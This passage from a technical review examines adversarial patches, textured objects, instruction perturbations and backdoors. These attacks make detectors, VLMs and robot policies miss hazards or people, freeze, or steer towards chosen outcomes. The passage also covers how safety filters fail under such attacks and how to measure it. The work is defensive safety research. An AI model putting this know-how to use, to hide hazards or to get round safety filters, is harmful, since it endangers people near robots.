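where ‖∇g‖ is the steepest rate at which g falls. A person whom the detector barely finds has a small g, and a person whose score is very sensitive to small changes has a large ‖∇g‖. Either makes the attack easier. Their full formula also accounts for curvature, since the margin may fall more slowly or quickly as the change grows.

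The prediction worked well for one standard attack. Its rank correlation (where 1 means a perfect ordering) with the number of steps the attack needed was 0.98 on one set of street images and 0.92 on another. For a second attack, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.70. The number of steps ranged from a few for the easiest images to more than a hundred for the hardest.

This suggests that an attacker who can choose the moment or the scene has an advantage, as when covering a hazard. It also suggests that partial covering and a patch could work together, because covering part of a person usually lowers the score before the patch has any effect.

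However, Xu and colleagues tested a single detector, YOLOv8s, with full access to its internals, and altered the images digitally. They also counted an attack as successful if at least one person in the image disappeared. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of hiding each of three people independently. It has a 66% chance of hiding at least one of them, but the person next to the robot's arm still has a 70% chance of being detected. The result is good evidence that difficulty varies predictably between images, but weak evidence about how often a particular person near a robot would disappear.

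### Grounding DINO and small VLMs

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) ran the most relevant test for robots in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. With full access to eleven models, they computed a separate patch for each and added it digitally to photographs of a single person. The models included Grounding DINO in two sizes, another open-vocabulary detector called YOLO-World, and five VLMs small enough to run on a robot's own computer. Each VLM had to give the coordinates of a box around the person.

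An attack succeeded if none of the model's boxes overlapped the true one by at least 0.5 on the measure described earlier. Liang and colleagues counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size. Their success rates therefore exclude people the model would have missed anyway or missed just because something covered them.

| Model | Attack success rate | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
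|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, tiny | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Grounding DINO, base | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| YOLO-World | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

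Three conventional detectors in the same test failed in 61.9% to 78.3% of images, so Grounding DINO was about as vulnerable as they were.

The kind of failure depends largely on how a model outputs a box. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin each box with a special marker, so a patch that makes the marker unlikely removes the whole box. The other three VLMs output the coordinates as ordinary text and almost always produce a box, so the patch can only move it.

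A misplaced box may be worse for a safety filter than no box. In AEGIS, the VLM names the hazard before the detector looks for it, so the software could treat an empty result as an error and stop the arm. A misplaced box would not trigger that error. If the box fits only the patch on someone's shirt, the keep-out region would cover part of the torso but not the hand reaching across the table.

Misplaced boxes became more common on images not used to compute the patches. On street scenes from a moving car, the tiny version of Grounding DINO still failed in 62.1% of images, but it returned no box in only 8.8%. In the other failures, it drew a box on the patch or elsewhere.

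The 0.5 overlap limit also leaves some damage uncounted. When Liang and colleagues required an overlap of 0.9, the failure rate of Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, although no boxes were missing. The patch seldom moved the box far, but it nearly always made the fit worse.

The wording of the request also affected the success rate. The patch for InternVL3 succeeded in 57.7% of images with the wording the researchers had used to compute it, and in 28.0% to 45.9% with three other wordings. For MiniCPM-V, the rate rose from 9.2% with the original wording to between 19.7% and 42.7% with the others. In AEGIS, the VLM chooses the search phrase, so an attacker may not know it in advance, but an unexpected phrase does not always weaken the attack.

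All of these are digital results. Liang and colleagues designed the patches to be printable but did not print any.

### When the attacker lacks the right model

Older results made Grounding DINO look much safer. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used other detectors to compute faint noise over whole images, then tested it on Grounding DINO. The noise lowered its accuracy score by only 4% to 9%, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise. One version of Faster R-CNN, which also wasn't used to compute the noise, lost 12% to 23%.

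The two results are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues used barely visible changes without access to the target model, while Liang and colleagues used a conspicuous patch made for the model they attacked. Since Grounding DINO is public, an attack tailored to it is realistic against any robot that uses it unmodified. A company that retrains the detector or keeps its choice of model secret may be closer to the situation Nguyen and colleagues tested.

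Nguyen and colleagues also found that scores drop more for small objects. Grounding DINO's score fell by 12% to 17% for objects that cover fewer than 1,024 pixels.

An attacker can also hide objects by tampering with the detector itself. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) considers a company that pays an outsider to adapt Grounding DINO to the company's images. The outsider secretly trains the detector to ignore a chosen kind of object whenever a certain visual trigger is near it. This attack requires a malicious supplier, so it is weak evidence of what a patch can do to an untampered model.

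### Segmentation models and scene descriptions

CORE and the systems of Brunke and Feng depend on segmentation models. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked one such model, SAM3, and two of its variants. SAM3 outlines everything that matches a short phrase. Using full access to SAM3, they computed one faint pattern and added it to every frame of a video. When the prompt was a phrase, the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines fell from 70.2% to 4.6%.

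SAM3 first estimates whether the named thing is present, and the attack lowers that estimate. As with the box markers in InternVL3, whether the model outputs anything depends on a single number. But the pattern covers the whole frame, so the attacker has to alter the camera's data. The experiment shows that phrase-based segmentation can fail almost completely, but it does not show that a printed object in the room could cause this failure.

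*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports that a trigger can also make outlines vanish in an earlier SAM model, but again only after someone has tampered with the model's training.

Evidence on VLMs that describe scenes is even more limited. *ADVEDM* (2025) presents an attack that removes one chosen object from what a robot's VLM perceives and leaves the rest of the scene intact. The model can then produce a plan that would be sensible if the object weren't there. If the object were a knife, the attack would suppress the hazard at the first step. However, the experiments measured the decisions of robots and other embodied agents, not lists of hazards.

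Attacks on such models are still a small part of the field. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 visual attacks in a table, and only one targets CLIP's image encoder. The others target conventional classifiers, detectors, trackers and similar models. None of the studies cited here put a printed patch in front of a VLM and asked it to list the hazards in view.

### On the object, beside it or across the room

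Nearly all of the patches and clothes above go on the target. An attacker would often find it easier to change something next to the target, particularly if the target is a knife.

*To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared how much different areas of an image contribute to hiding an object. Scores ranged from 0% for the least influential area in an image to 100% for the most influential. For the detector YOLOv3, areas inside the object averaged 30.7% and areas outside it 8.7%. Areas inside the object averaged higher for all nine detectors, but the gap was smallest for DETR, an early transformer detector, at 12.0% against 9.4%.

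One possible reason is that transformers combine information from all over the image, so an object's surroundings have more influence. If Grounding DINO behaves the same way, a pattern beside a knife might be almost as effective as one on it. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not test Grounding DINO and altered the images digitally. None of the studies cited here tested a printed patch far from the object, such as a poster on the wall behind it.

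### Textured objects on a table

In *Tex3D*, the closest study to the table scene, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed colour patterns for the whole surface of household objects, 3D-printed the objects and had a real robot arm try to pick them up and place them. The arm failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with the textured objects and in 40.8% to 50.8% with flat patches. In simulation, turning the object reduced the failure rate with a flat patch from 100% to 63.4%, while the rate with a textured object stayed above 80%.

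Plain colour changes had little effect in simulation, so the failures came from the computed pattern and not simply from an unfamiliar appearance. The patterns also transferred between robot policies, though less reliably. Patterns computed for the OpenVLA policy made π0.5 fail in 28% to 37% of trials, compared with 1% to 6% without an attack.

But these are task failures, and Chen and colleagues deliberately left the objects' shape and identity intact. A VLM or detector might still recognise a textured mug that the policy fails to pick up. *Tex3D* adds to the evidence on hiding by showing that a computed pattern on a small, curved object can still affect a model after manufacture, at close range and from changing angles.

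### People, blades and glass

How much room an object offers for a pattern depends on its size in the image. An object of width w at distance Z appears about f · w / Z pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 600, typical sizes would be:

| Target | Size in the image | Room for a pattern | Evidence in the studies cited here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso, 2 m away | 135 × 180 pixels | Clothing | Real clothes against conventional detectors, digital patches against Grounding DINO |
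| Hand, 1 m away | 60 × 108 pixels | Little, unless gloved | No test of a hand on its own |
| Knife blade, 1 m away | 18 × 108 pixels | A narrow strip | No dedicated test |
| Clear drinking glass, 1 m away | 42 × 90 pixels | A curved, transparent surface | No dedicated test |
| Opaque mug or vase, 1 m away | About the same as the glass | The whole surface | Textures that make a robot policy fail, but no test of hiding |

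A robot arm is most likely to encounter a person's hand and forearm, not a whole standing figure. Thys and colleagues avoided image collections in which a hand alone may count as a person, because the variety made it hard to place a patch consistently. That variety may make hands harder to hide, so the high success rates for clothing don't apply to them. A patterned sleeve might hide a forearm, but none of these studies tested one.

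A blade's small size both hinders and helps an attacker. It leaves very little surface to work with, and the results for clothing suggest that this matters a great deal, but detectors also lose small objects more easily. The blade in the table covers about 1,900 pixels. At 1.5 metres it would cover fewer than 900, which would put it in the size group most affected in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Those tests used COCO, whose 80 categories include knives and wine glasses, but the results are grouped by size, with no separate figure for either object.

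A printed pattern on clear glass would cover the transparent surface that makes the glass hard to see, and would give a depth camera something to measure. An attacker would probably gain more by leaving the glass as it is and relying on the background. Opaque crockery seems a more likely target because it is often decorated, so a computed pattern need not look out of place.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* has the nearest result for an object other than a person, in a small trial with printed patches. In one example, the detector's top answer for a bicycle changed from "bicycle", with a score of 0.95, to "motorbike", with a score of 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have missed the bicycle, but with a threshold of 0.3 it would have reported a motorbike.

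## How does hiding a hazard differ from making the robot fail its task?

Most attacks on VLAs, like Chen and colleagues' textured objects, are designed to make the robot fail its task. They target the policy that proposes the arm's movements and may leave the filter's list of hazards intact. Hazard suppression instead removes the knife from that list while the policy keeps working.

### Attacks that make the policy fail

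*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a typical aim, which is to compute one patch that works across many images and either raises the policy's error on its task or pushes its actions away from the ones it would normally produce. Action errors are easy to calculate, but they don't show whether the robot fails, because a policy that keeps receiving new images can often correct a bad movement. Many researchers therefore evaluate the policy over whole episodes.

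Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, tested a small textured ball in the robot's workspace. To compute the texture, they only needed to query the target models, π0 and RDT, and observe the resulting movements. In 13 simulated tasks, such as opening a laptop, the ball lowered the success rate by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the model and scene type.

These similar drops had very different effects. On a tidy table, π0's success rate fell from about three-quarters to just over a third, so the ball made π0 fail about half of the tasks it would have completed. In cluttered scenes with varied lighting, the rate fell from about 35% to 2%, so almost every task failed. In five tasks on a real two-armed robot, a 3D-printed ball lowered success from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT.

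Yang and colleagues also measured how far the ball pushed the gripper off its usual path:

D = (1/T) · Σ ‖x_t − x'_t‖ / ‖x_T − x_0‖

Here x_t is the gripper's position at step t without the ball, x'_t is its position with the ball, and T is the number of steps. D is the average displacement as a fraction of the straight-line distance between the start and end of the normal path. It averaged between 0.19 and 0.27. If the normal path starts and ends 50 centimetres apart, a D of 0.25 means the gripper was 12.5 centimetres out of place on average. That is enough to reach a knife the normal path would have missed, but D does not measure the direction of the error, and the team did not count collisions.

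Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, studied an attacker who has some information from inside the model but sees only the start of an episode, and must then use one fixed patch for the rest. With 30 frames, the patch made OpenVLA fail in 72.8% to 90.7% of simulated episodes, depending on the group of tasks, and in 81.0% on average. With 10 frames, the average was 58.7%. On a real arm, a printed patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% in one task and from 58% to 8% in another, with 50 trials per condition.

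The 81.0% includes episodes that would have failed anyway. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA on the same four groups of tasks. It failed in 23.5% of episodes with no patch and in 39.5% with a harmless patch in view. If those rates also apply to the partial-view experiment, the attack caused failures in about 75% of the episodes that would have succeeded with no patch, or about 69% of those that would have succeeded with a harmless one.

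The harmless patch serves as a control, because any unfamiliar object may disturb a policy. Yang and colleagues did not test a plain ball, so some of the drop they measured may have come from the ball's presence rather than its texture.

An attacker can also try to stop the robot. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes faint changes to a camera image that make a VLA output a signal to stop or do nothing. The attacker needs full access to the model and must be able to alter the image data, but doesn't need to know the user's instruction. The attack froze OpenVLA with 95.4% of the altered images, SpatialVLA with 73.3% and π0 with 59.8%, an average of 76.2%. Random noise froze OpenVLA with 8.3% of images and never froze the other two. All the tests were in simulation.

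Freezing can last longer than other kinds of disruption. A wrong movement often changes what the camera sees, which can break the attack, whereas a stationary arm leaves the image nearly unchanged. Wang and colleagues also point out that an operator may mistake a frozen robot for one that has finished its task or is on standby.

### Steering the robot towards a chosen action

Some attackers want a particular movement or outcome. Han and colleagues, for example, computed natural-looking patches that push a VLA towards a chosen action, such as staying still or moving forward. When they could observe only the model's actions, OpenVLA failed in 79.3% or 86.0% of episodes, depending on which version of the model they used to compute the patch. A variant of π0 failed in every episode.

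Han and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures count failed tasks rather than movements the attacker chose. Their test on a real arm gives more direct evidence of control. The arm was putting bread in a basket and stopped when a printed patch came into view. It resumed when someone removed the patch and stopped again when the patch returned. This demonstration covers only one task, so it does not show how reliably the patch works.

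Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a stricter definition of success, in which the robot had to fail its original task and also produce the attacker's chosen outcome. They changed a few characters in the written instruction and left the camera images alone. In one example, a robot that should have put a bowl on the stove put it on a plate. The team counted only episodes in which the robot could complete either task when given a clear instruction. On seven of nine VLAs, the attack succeeded in more than 90% of these episodes.

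Steering is harder than causing a failure because the robot has to keep doing roughly what the attacker wants. Puthumanaillam and colleagues compare the attacked robot with one that follows a path to the attacker's chosen outcome. The distance δ_K between their final states satisfies

δ_K ≤ L · Σ α^(K−1−k) · ε_k

where the sum runs over the K steps of the episode, numbered from 0, ε_k is the difference between the attacked action and the one that would lead to the chosen outcome, L limits how much an action can change the robot's state, and α limits how fast an existing gap can grow. With α = 1.1 and 20 steps, an error in the first step can count about six times as much as an equal error in the last. To guarantee the chosen outcome with this bound, an attacker must keep all these errors small. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail has no such requirement.

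Steering falls between disruption and hazard suppression. It targets the policy, but the attacker could choose a path that leads straight to a hazard, such as a knife. The filter can still stop the arm if the knife has a correct keep-out region, but if the knife is missing from the hazard list, the arm could collide with it.

The headline figures for these attacks are hard to compare because each team measured something different:

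| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured ball, Yang and colleagues | The model's responses to queries | Drop in task success rate | 31.2 to 39.9 points |
| Patch from a partial view, Wang and colleagues | Some internal information and the start of an episode | Failed episodes | 72.8% to 90.7% with 30 frames |
| Freezing, Wang and colleagues | Full access to the model and control of the image data | Images that stop the robot | 59.8% to 95.4% |
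| Natural-looking patch, Han and colleagues | The model's actions | Failed episodes | 79.3% to 100% |
| Altered instruction, Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Control of the instruction and many queries | Original task failed and chosen outcome reached | 82.8% to 97.5% |

None of these measures shows whether a hazard lost its keep-out region.

### Five differences between the two aims

| | Making the policy fail | Hiding a hazard |
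|---|---|---|
| Component attacked | The policy that proposes actions | The models that name and locate hazards |
| Goal | Wrong movements, no movement or an unfinished task | A keep-out region that is missing, too small or of the wrong kind |
| What an operator would notice | Erratic movement, a stopped arm or an unfinished task | Possibly nothing until the arm touches the hazard |
| How long the effect must last | Usually long enough to prevent recovery | From the hazard query until the arm has passed the hazard |
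| What the filter can still do | Keep the arm out of correctly built regions | Protect only the hazards that remain on its list |

The last row matters most for safety. In the earlier worked example, the filter applies the same speed limit near the knife whether the nominal action comes from a competent policy or a disrupted one. The gripper therefore stays at least 10 centimetres away even if a patch makes the policy drive towards the knife for the whole episode.

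A safety filter cannot make the robot resume its task. If the policy freezes near a stationary knife, the filter leaves the arm where it is, because standing still meets the control barrier function (CBF) condition. If a person's hand moves towards the frozen arm, a filter that tracks the hand and runs separately from the policy may still make the arm back away.

A robot can also collide with obstacles when its constraints are correct. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested filters on a simulated humanoid robot with increasing numbers of obstacles. With a CBF filter and no deliberate errors in the distances, the robot spent no time steps in collision among 5 obstacles, 35 among 15 and 106 among 30. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found that filters can also fail around known obstacles because their settings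 don't suit the task or no safe action is available.

Hiding a hazard may also require affecting fewer images than making the robot fail its task. A SafeLIBERO episode of 300 steps lasts 15 seconds, and the policy receives new images throughout. Wang and colleagues, who studied the attacker with a partial view, found that an older type of patch caused only brief deviations, and the robot usually recovered. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's system, one wrong answer can leave a hazard unprotected for a whole episode, and CORE would get only about three answers from its VLM in 15 seconds.

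An operator can see that a task has failed, even if the cause is unclear. When an attack hides a hazard, the arm moves normally and the filter reports no problem. If the arm knocks the knife towards someone while carrying the cup, the software may still record the task as completed.

### A completed task can still cause harm

A robot can cause harm whether or not it completes its task, so there are four possible outcomes. The arm may deliver the cup safely, deliver it but hit the knife on the way, stop without touching anything, or hit the knife and fail to deliver the cup. Studies of attacks on policies usually measure how often the task fails, which combines the last two outcomes. Hazard suppression can cause either outcome with a collision, but the task failure rate doesn't include collisions where the cup still arrives.

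Hu and colleagues did not report how often task success and collisions occurred together, but their separate rates for task success and collision avoidance give a minimum. With the full range of actions and no filter, π0.5 completed 57.8% of SafeLIBERO tasks but avoided collisions in only 17.1% of episodes. Even if every collision-free episode was a success, the robot must have completed the task but had a collision in at least 40.7% of episodes, or at least 70% of the successful ones.

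The same reasoning gives a range for each combination, with and without the AEGIS filter:

| Outcome | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, no collision | 0% to 17.1% | 36.4% to 67.5% |
| Task completed, collision | 40.7% to 57.8% | 0% to 31.1% |
| Task failed, no collision | 0% to 17.1% | 1.4% to 32.5% |
| Task failed, collision | 25.1% to 42.2% | 0% to 31.1% |

These collisions stand in for harm, because the obstacles were everyday objects and bumping into a milk carton may do no damage.

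Task success is a poor measure of hazard suppression. Based on tests with no attacker, an attack that stopped AEGIS from building any ellipsoid should reduce task success from 67.5% to 57.8% and increase the share of episodes with collisions from 31.1% to 82.9%. A researcher who recorded only task success might conclude that the attack had little effect.

The collisions would cause some of the drop in task success. Hu and colleagues observed that the unfiltered arm sometimes knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up.

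### Does a missing constraint need a second attack?

Hiding a knife leads to a collision only if the arm's path would have met the knife anyway. If m is the probability that the knife has no keep-out region and p is the probability that the unfiltered path meets it, the probability of a collision is roughly m · p, assuming the two events are independent.

Suppose an attack raises m from 10% to 60%. If p is 80%, the collision rate rises from 8% to 48%. If p is 2%, it rises only from 0.2% to 1.2%. The attack hides the knife equally often in both cases, but the harm depends on where the arm normally goes.

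SafeLIBERO is close to the high end, as the unfiltered π0.5 policy collided in over 80% of episodes. In such scenes, an attacker would not need to attack the policy as well. But Hu and colleagues designed these scenes to make collisions likely, because the arm rarely hits anything in the original LIBERO tasks. The 80% figure is therefore evidence that a competent policy may not avoid an obstacle in its way, but it doesn't measure how often household objects are in the way.

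To cause a collision in a scene with a low p, an attacker could try to combine suppression with steering. This should be harder than either attack alone because it would have to work on both the policy and the source of the constraints, perhaps at different moments.

### Where the distinction becomes less clear

A disrupted policy can injure someone even when no hazard is hidden. The arm might drop a heavy pan, freeze while holding something hot, or swing into an object that the filter doesn't protect. Such collisions are a particular concern with AEGIS, which protects against only one obstacle and constrains only the gripper. The experiments with the textured ball and the printed patches measured task success and changes in movement, so they don't show how often disruption causes harm.

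One manipulation may also affect both the policy and the VLM that searches for hazards, because a patch on the table can appear in the images that both use. In the partial-view experiment, the patch shifted the policy's attention from the objects named in the instruction to the background or to areas near the patch. Something similar might happen when a VLM looks for a knife, but the team did not test this.

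The risk may be greater if the filter relies on the policy's view of the scene. *Your Model Already Knows* presents a filter guided by the policy's attention, so a patch that shifts this attention could in principle both disrupt the robot's movements and misplace the constraint. A filter that shares an image encoder with the policy could have a similar weakness.

The distinction is more reliable for classifying effects than for classifying attacks, because a single patch can make the robot fail its task, hide a hazard, or do both. A high rate of one effect is weak evidence about the rate of the other.

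### How to measure hazard suppression

A proper test has to follow each hazard through the system and record four results:

1. Whether the VLM named the hazard.
2. Whether the detector or segmentation model located it.
3. Whether the keep-out region enclosed all of it, with the intended margin.
4. Whether the robot entered the region that a correct system would have built.

For the last result, the tester needs the hazard's true position and shape, which a simulator can provide. The filter's own value of h is not enough, because it can stay positive when the region is too small.

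Each result also needs a baseline from the same scenes without the attack. Suppose that a system normally names 95% of hazards, locates 95% of those it names, and fully encloses 90% of those it locates. It then protects

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 81.2%

of all hazards. If a patch reduces the share it locates to 60% and changes nothing else, the system protects 51.3%. Provided that the patch doesn't cause any new detections, it has removed protection from about 37% of the hazards that the system would otherwise have protected.

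Recording each step separately also shows which step failed. If the VLM still names the knife but the detector draws the box in the wrong place, changing the hazard prompt is unlikely to help. If the region is correct but the robot enters it, the filter or the robot's controller failed.

A tester could separate suppression from disruption by giving the manipulated image to the policy, the hazard query, both or neither. A simulator can do this by rendering two versions of every camera image. If collisions rise when only the hazard query receives the manipulated version, the cause is suppression. If they rise when only the policy receives it, the attack is causing collisions despite constraints still in place. Repeating the comparison with a harmless patch would show how much of each effect comes from merely adding an object.

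A tester could also use Puthumanaillam and colleagues' method of selecting episodes to report how often the attack causes a collision in scenes where the system normally protects the hazard and the unfiltered arm would hit it. This rate would measure how well the attack works when it has a chance to cause harm. The tester should also report the rate over all scenes, because the selected scenes may be rare.

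### What zero misses can prove

A system that never misses a hazard in testing may still miss some in use. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a robot misses no hazards in 300 trials, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a robot that passes 200 hazards a day would leave two of them unprotected on an average day. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a miss.

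Experiments on real robots are usually much smaller. The test of the printed patch used 50 trials per condition, so even a perfect result would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%. Ravichandran and colleagues saw no enforcement failures by CORE's filter in 30 runs on a real robot, which by the same rule is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

The rule applies only when there are no misses. A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. The trials must also be independent, so 300 frames from one video of the same knife do not count as 300 trials. The result covers only scenes like those in the test, not arrangements that an attacker chooses.

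### No complete test yet

No one appears to have published an experiment that follows an attack from the camera image through a VLM's list of hazards and a barrier filter to a collision. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for VLAs, lists standardised evaluation among the field's open problems.

Ghosh and colleagues come closest on the filter side. They crowded the robot with obstacles and also corrupted the distances the filters received, adding random errors in one set of tests and delaying the information by up to 10 steps in another. The CBF filter's results stayed fairly stable under random errors, while a filter that pushes the robot away from obstacles with simulated repulsive forces did much worse. The results cover a single simulated task, and the team calls them preliminary.

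Every obstacle stayed on the filter's list in this experiment, which did not involve a VLM or a manipulated image. Random errors also make an obstacle seem too close at some steps and too far away at others, so a later measurement can correct an earlier one. But if the knife is missing from the list, the filter has no distance to correct. The filter in *GUARDIAN* (2026) also addresses a different problem, noisy estimates of the system's state when its perception model is under attack.

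Liang and colleagues showed that patches can make Grounding DINO miss a person, and Burbano and colleagues showed that signs can make a VLM choose a dangerous roof. Neither experiment included a safety filter. Hu and colleagues tested a safety filter that depends on a VLM and Grounding DINO, but did not attack it.

Multiplying the failure rates from these experiments would give a misleading estimate of the collision rate under attack. Patches made Grounding DINO fail in 54.9% to 63.6% of images, and the unfiltered π0.5 policy collided in 82.9% of SafeLIBERO episodes, so the product is around 50%. But the patches were digital and hid people, while the SafeLIBERO obstacles were household objects. A failed detection might also make the software stop the arm, and a slightly misplaced box might still produce a useful keep-out region. The actual rate could be much lower than 50%, or higher if the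 same patch also disrupts the policy.

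## Can the safety filter be built so that a missed hazard is still avoided?

AEGIS makes the robot avoid only the hazards that the VLM names. A designer can instead make the filter avoid everything in view except the object the robot has to touch. Hiding a knife from the VLM then achieves much less, because the filter no longer needs the VLM to name the knife in order to avoid it. But the filter still needs a way to find the objects and recognise the target, and avoiding so many objects may stop the robot from doing useful work.

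### Protecting everything except the target

KNOWS, the filter in *Your Model Already Knows*, fits an ellipsoid around every movable object without making a hazard query. At the start of an episode, a segmentation model outlines the objects, and the software combines the outlines with depth data to fit the ellipsoids. It then keeps their shapes fixed and updates their positions 20 times a second.

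To work out what the robot is reaching for, KNOWS reads the VLA's attention, a set of weights that determine how much each part of the image influences the model's output. The VLA computes many such sets in parallel, in units called heads. In four trial episodes, the researchers looked for the head that focused most strongly on the object to pick up or, later, on the place to put it. The software uses this head to calculate an attention density for each object:

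density = (attention on the object in recent frames) / (area of the object in those frames)

Without the division, a large or nearby object could rank first just by filling more of the image. The object with the highest density counts as the target only if its score exceeds the next highest by a set amount, say 0.2. If the cup scores 0.7 and the knife 0.3, KNOWS exempts the cup. If they score 0.5 and 0.4, it exempts nothing, and the arm cannot grasp the cup until the signal becomes clearer.

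The researchers compared KNOWS with the AEGIS-style filter described earlier, which starts with the obstacle's true position and keeps it fixed. These are the collision rates, with the static figures averaged over two obstacle positions:

| Task group | Static obstacle, fixed filter | Static obstacle, KNOWS | Moving obstacle, fixed filter | Moving obstacle, KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 30.3% | 29.8% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
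| Object | 7.5% | 12.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Goal | 22.5% | 25.5% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Long | 23.0% | 42.5% | 80.5% | 34.0% |

KNOWS did far better than the fixed filter with moving obstacles, but worse in seven of the eight static tests. Most of the static differences were small, except in the Long group with an obstacle in the arm's path, where KNOWS collided in 39.5% of episodes and the fixed filter in 14.0%.

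The static comparison favours the fixed filter, which never has to identify the obstacle. Across the eight static tests, the arm collided in 20.8% of episodes with the fixed filter, 27.4% with KNOWS and 82.3% with no filter. Suppose the fixed filter relied on a VLM that missed the obstacle in a share q of episodes, and that the arm then collided as often as it does with no filter. The collision rate would be

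20.8% + q · (82.3% − 20.8%)

This exceeds the rate for KNOWS once q is above about 11%. An attack on the VLM could easily push q past that point, but the estimate assumes the same attack leaves KNOWS's segmentation and attention intact.

### How KNOWS could still miss a hazard

An object that the segmentation model doesn't outline gets no ellipsoid. The researchers trained this model to find objects that a robot can handle, so a designer would have to add people's hands to its training. The model also belongs to the YOLO family of detectors, and hiding patches can fool some of them. KNOWS fits its ellipsoids only at the start of an episode, so a hand that arrives later would have no protection unless the software repeated the fitting.

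An attack that concentrates the policy's attention on the knife could also make KNOWS treat the knife as the target and remove its keep-out region, just when the policy may be moving towards it. Comparing the apparent target with the object named in the instruction might catch this. An attack that scatters the policy's attention should be fairly harmless, because KNOWS then keeps every keep-out region.

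The attention signal also seems less reliable in episodes where the policy fails. In 80 episodes from the Long group, early attention on the correct object separated successes from failures with a score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A filter that depends on this signal may therefore identify the target least well when the policy is already failing.

### Barriers built from depth

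VLPSA, the filter of Wilkinson and colleagues, doesn't need to separate the scene into objects. It divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark each one as occupied or free. It then computes h by solving Poisson's equation in the free space:

∇²h = f, with h = 0 on every occupied surface

∇²h is the sum of h's second derivatives in the three directions, and f is a negative function that the designer chooses. The solution is zero at every surface and positive everywhere between them. In one dimension, for example, with f = −c and a gap of width L between two objects, the solution is

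h(x) = (c/2) · x · (L − x)

The value is highest midway between the objects and is the same whether they are knives or sponges. The filter applies the CBF condition at hundreds of points spread over the arm and anything the gripper holds.

Wilkinson and colleagues tested VLPSA on SafeLIBERO. They gave AEGIS the obstacle's true label instead of querying a VLM, so it could not miss the hazard:

| Result | No filter | AEGIS with true labels | VLPSA |
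|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided collisions | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
| Completed the task | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Completed the task without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

Even with the correct label, AEGIS had about three times as many collisions as VLPSA. Most of that difference seems to come from VLPSA's protection of the held object. Without the points on that object, VLPSA's avoidance rate fell to 76.7%, not far above AEGIS's, so the experiment is weak evidence that VLPSA detects obstacles better. VLPSA's advantage against hazard suppression comes from its design, which has no hazard name for an attacker to remove.

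The team also ran VLPSA on a real arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The arm moved a banana to a bowl in a cluttered scene, and in another trial it completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The barrier value stayed positive throughout, but the software computed it from its own map. There were also too few demonstrations to estimate a failure rate.

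VLPSA can still miss a hazard in several ways. It cannot protect an obstacle that no sensor has observed, such as a hand behind a box. The designer could treat unseen cells as occupied, but every box on the table would then have a forbidden zone behind it. The software may also erase clear objects from the map, because it clears a cell when the sensors detect surfaces well beyond it. This could happen to a drinking glass if the sensors detect the table through it.

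The system also has to rely on object names when the robot must touch something. On the real arm, a detector drew boxes around the banana and the bowl, and the software cleared those areas of the map so that the gripper could reach them. If the detector drew the banana's box around a knife instead, the filter would no longer keep the gripper away from the knife. A person's hand reaching for the banana might also fall inside the cleared area.

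### What geometry cannot supply

A filter that knows only which cells are occupied has to give every object the same margin. Suppose 2 centimetres is enough for a sponge, but a hand needs 20. A gripper 10 centimetres wide needs a 14-centimetre gap between two objects with the smaller margin and a 50-centimetre gap with the larger one. The larger margin would block most movements on a crowded table, but the smaller one would let the gripper pass 2 centimetres from someone's fingers.

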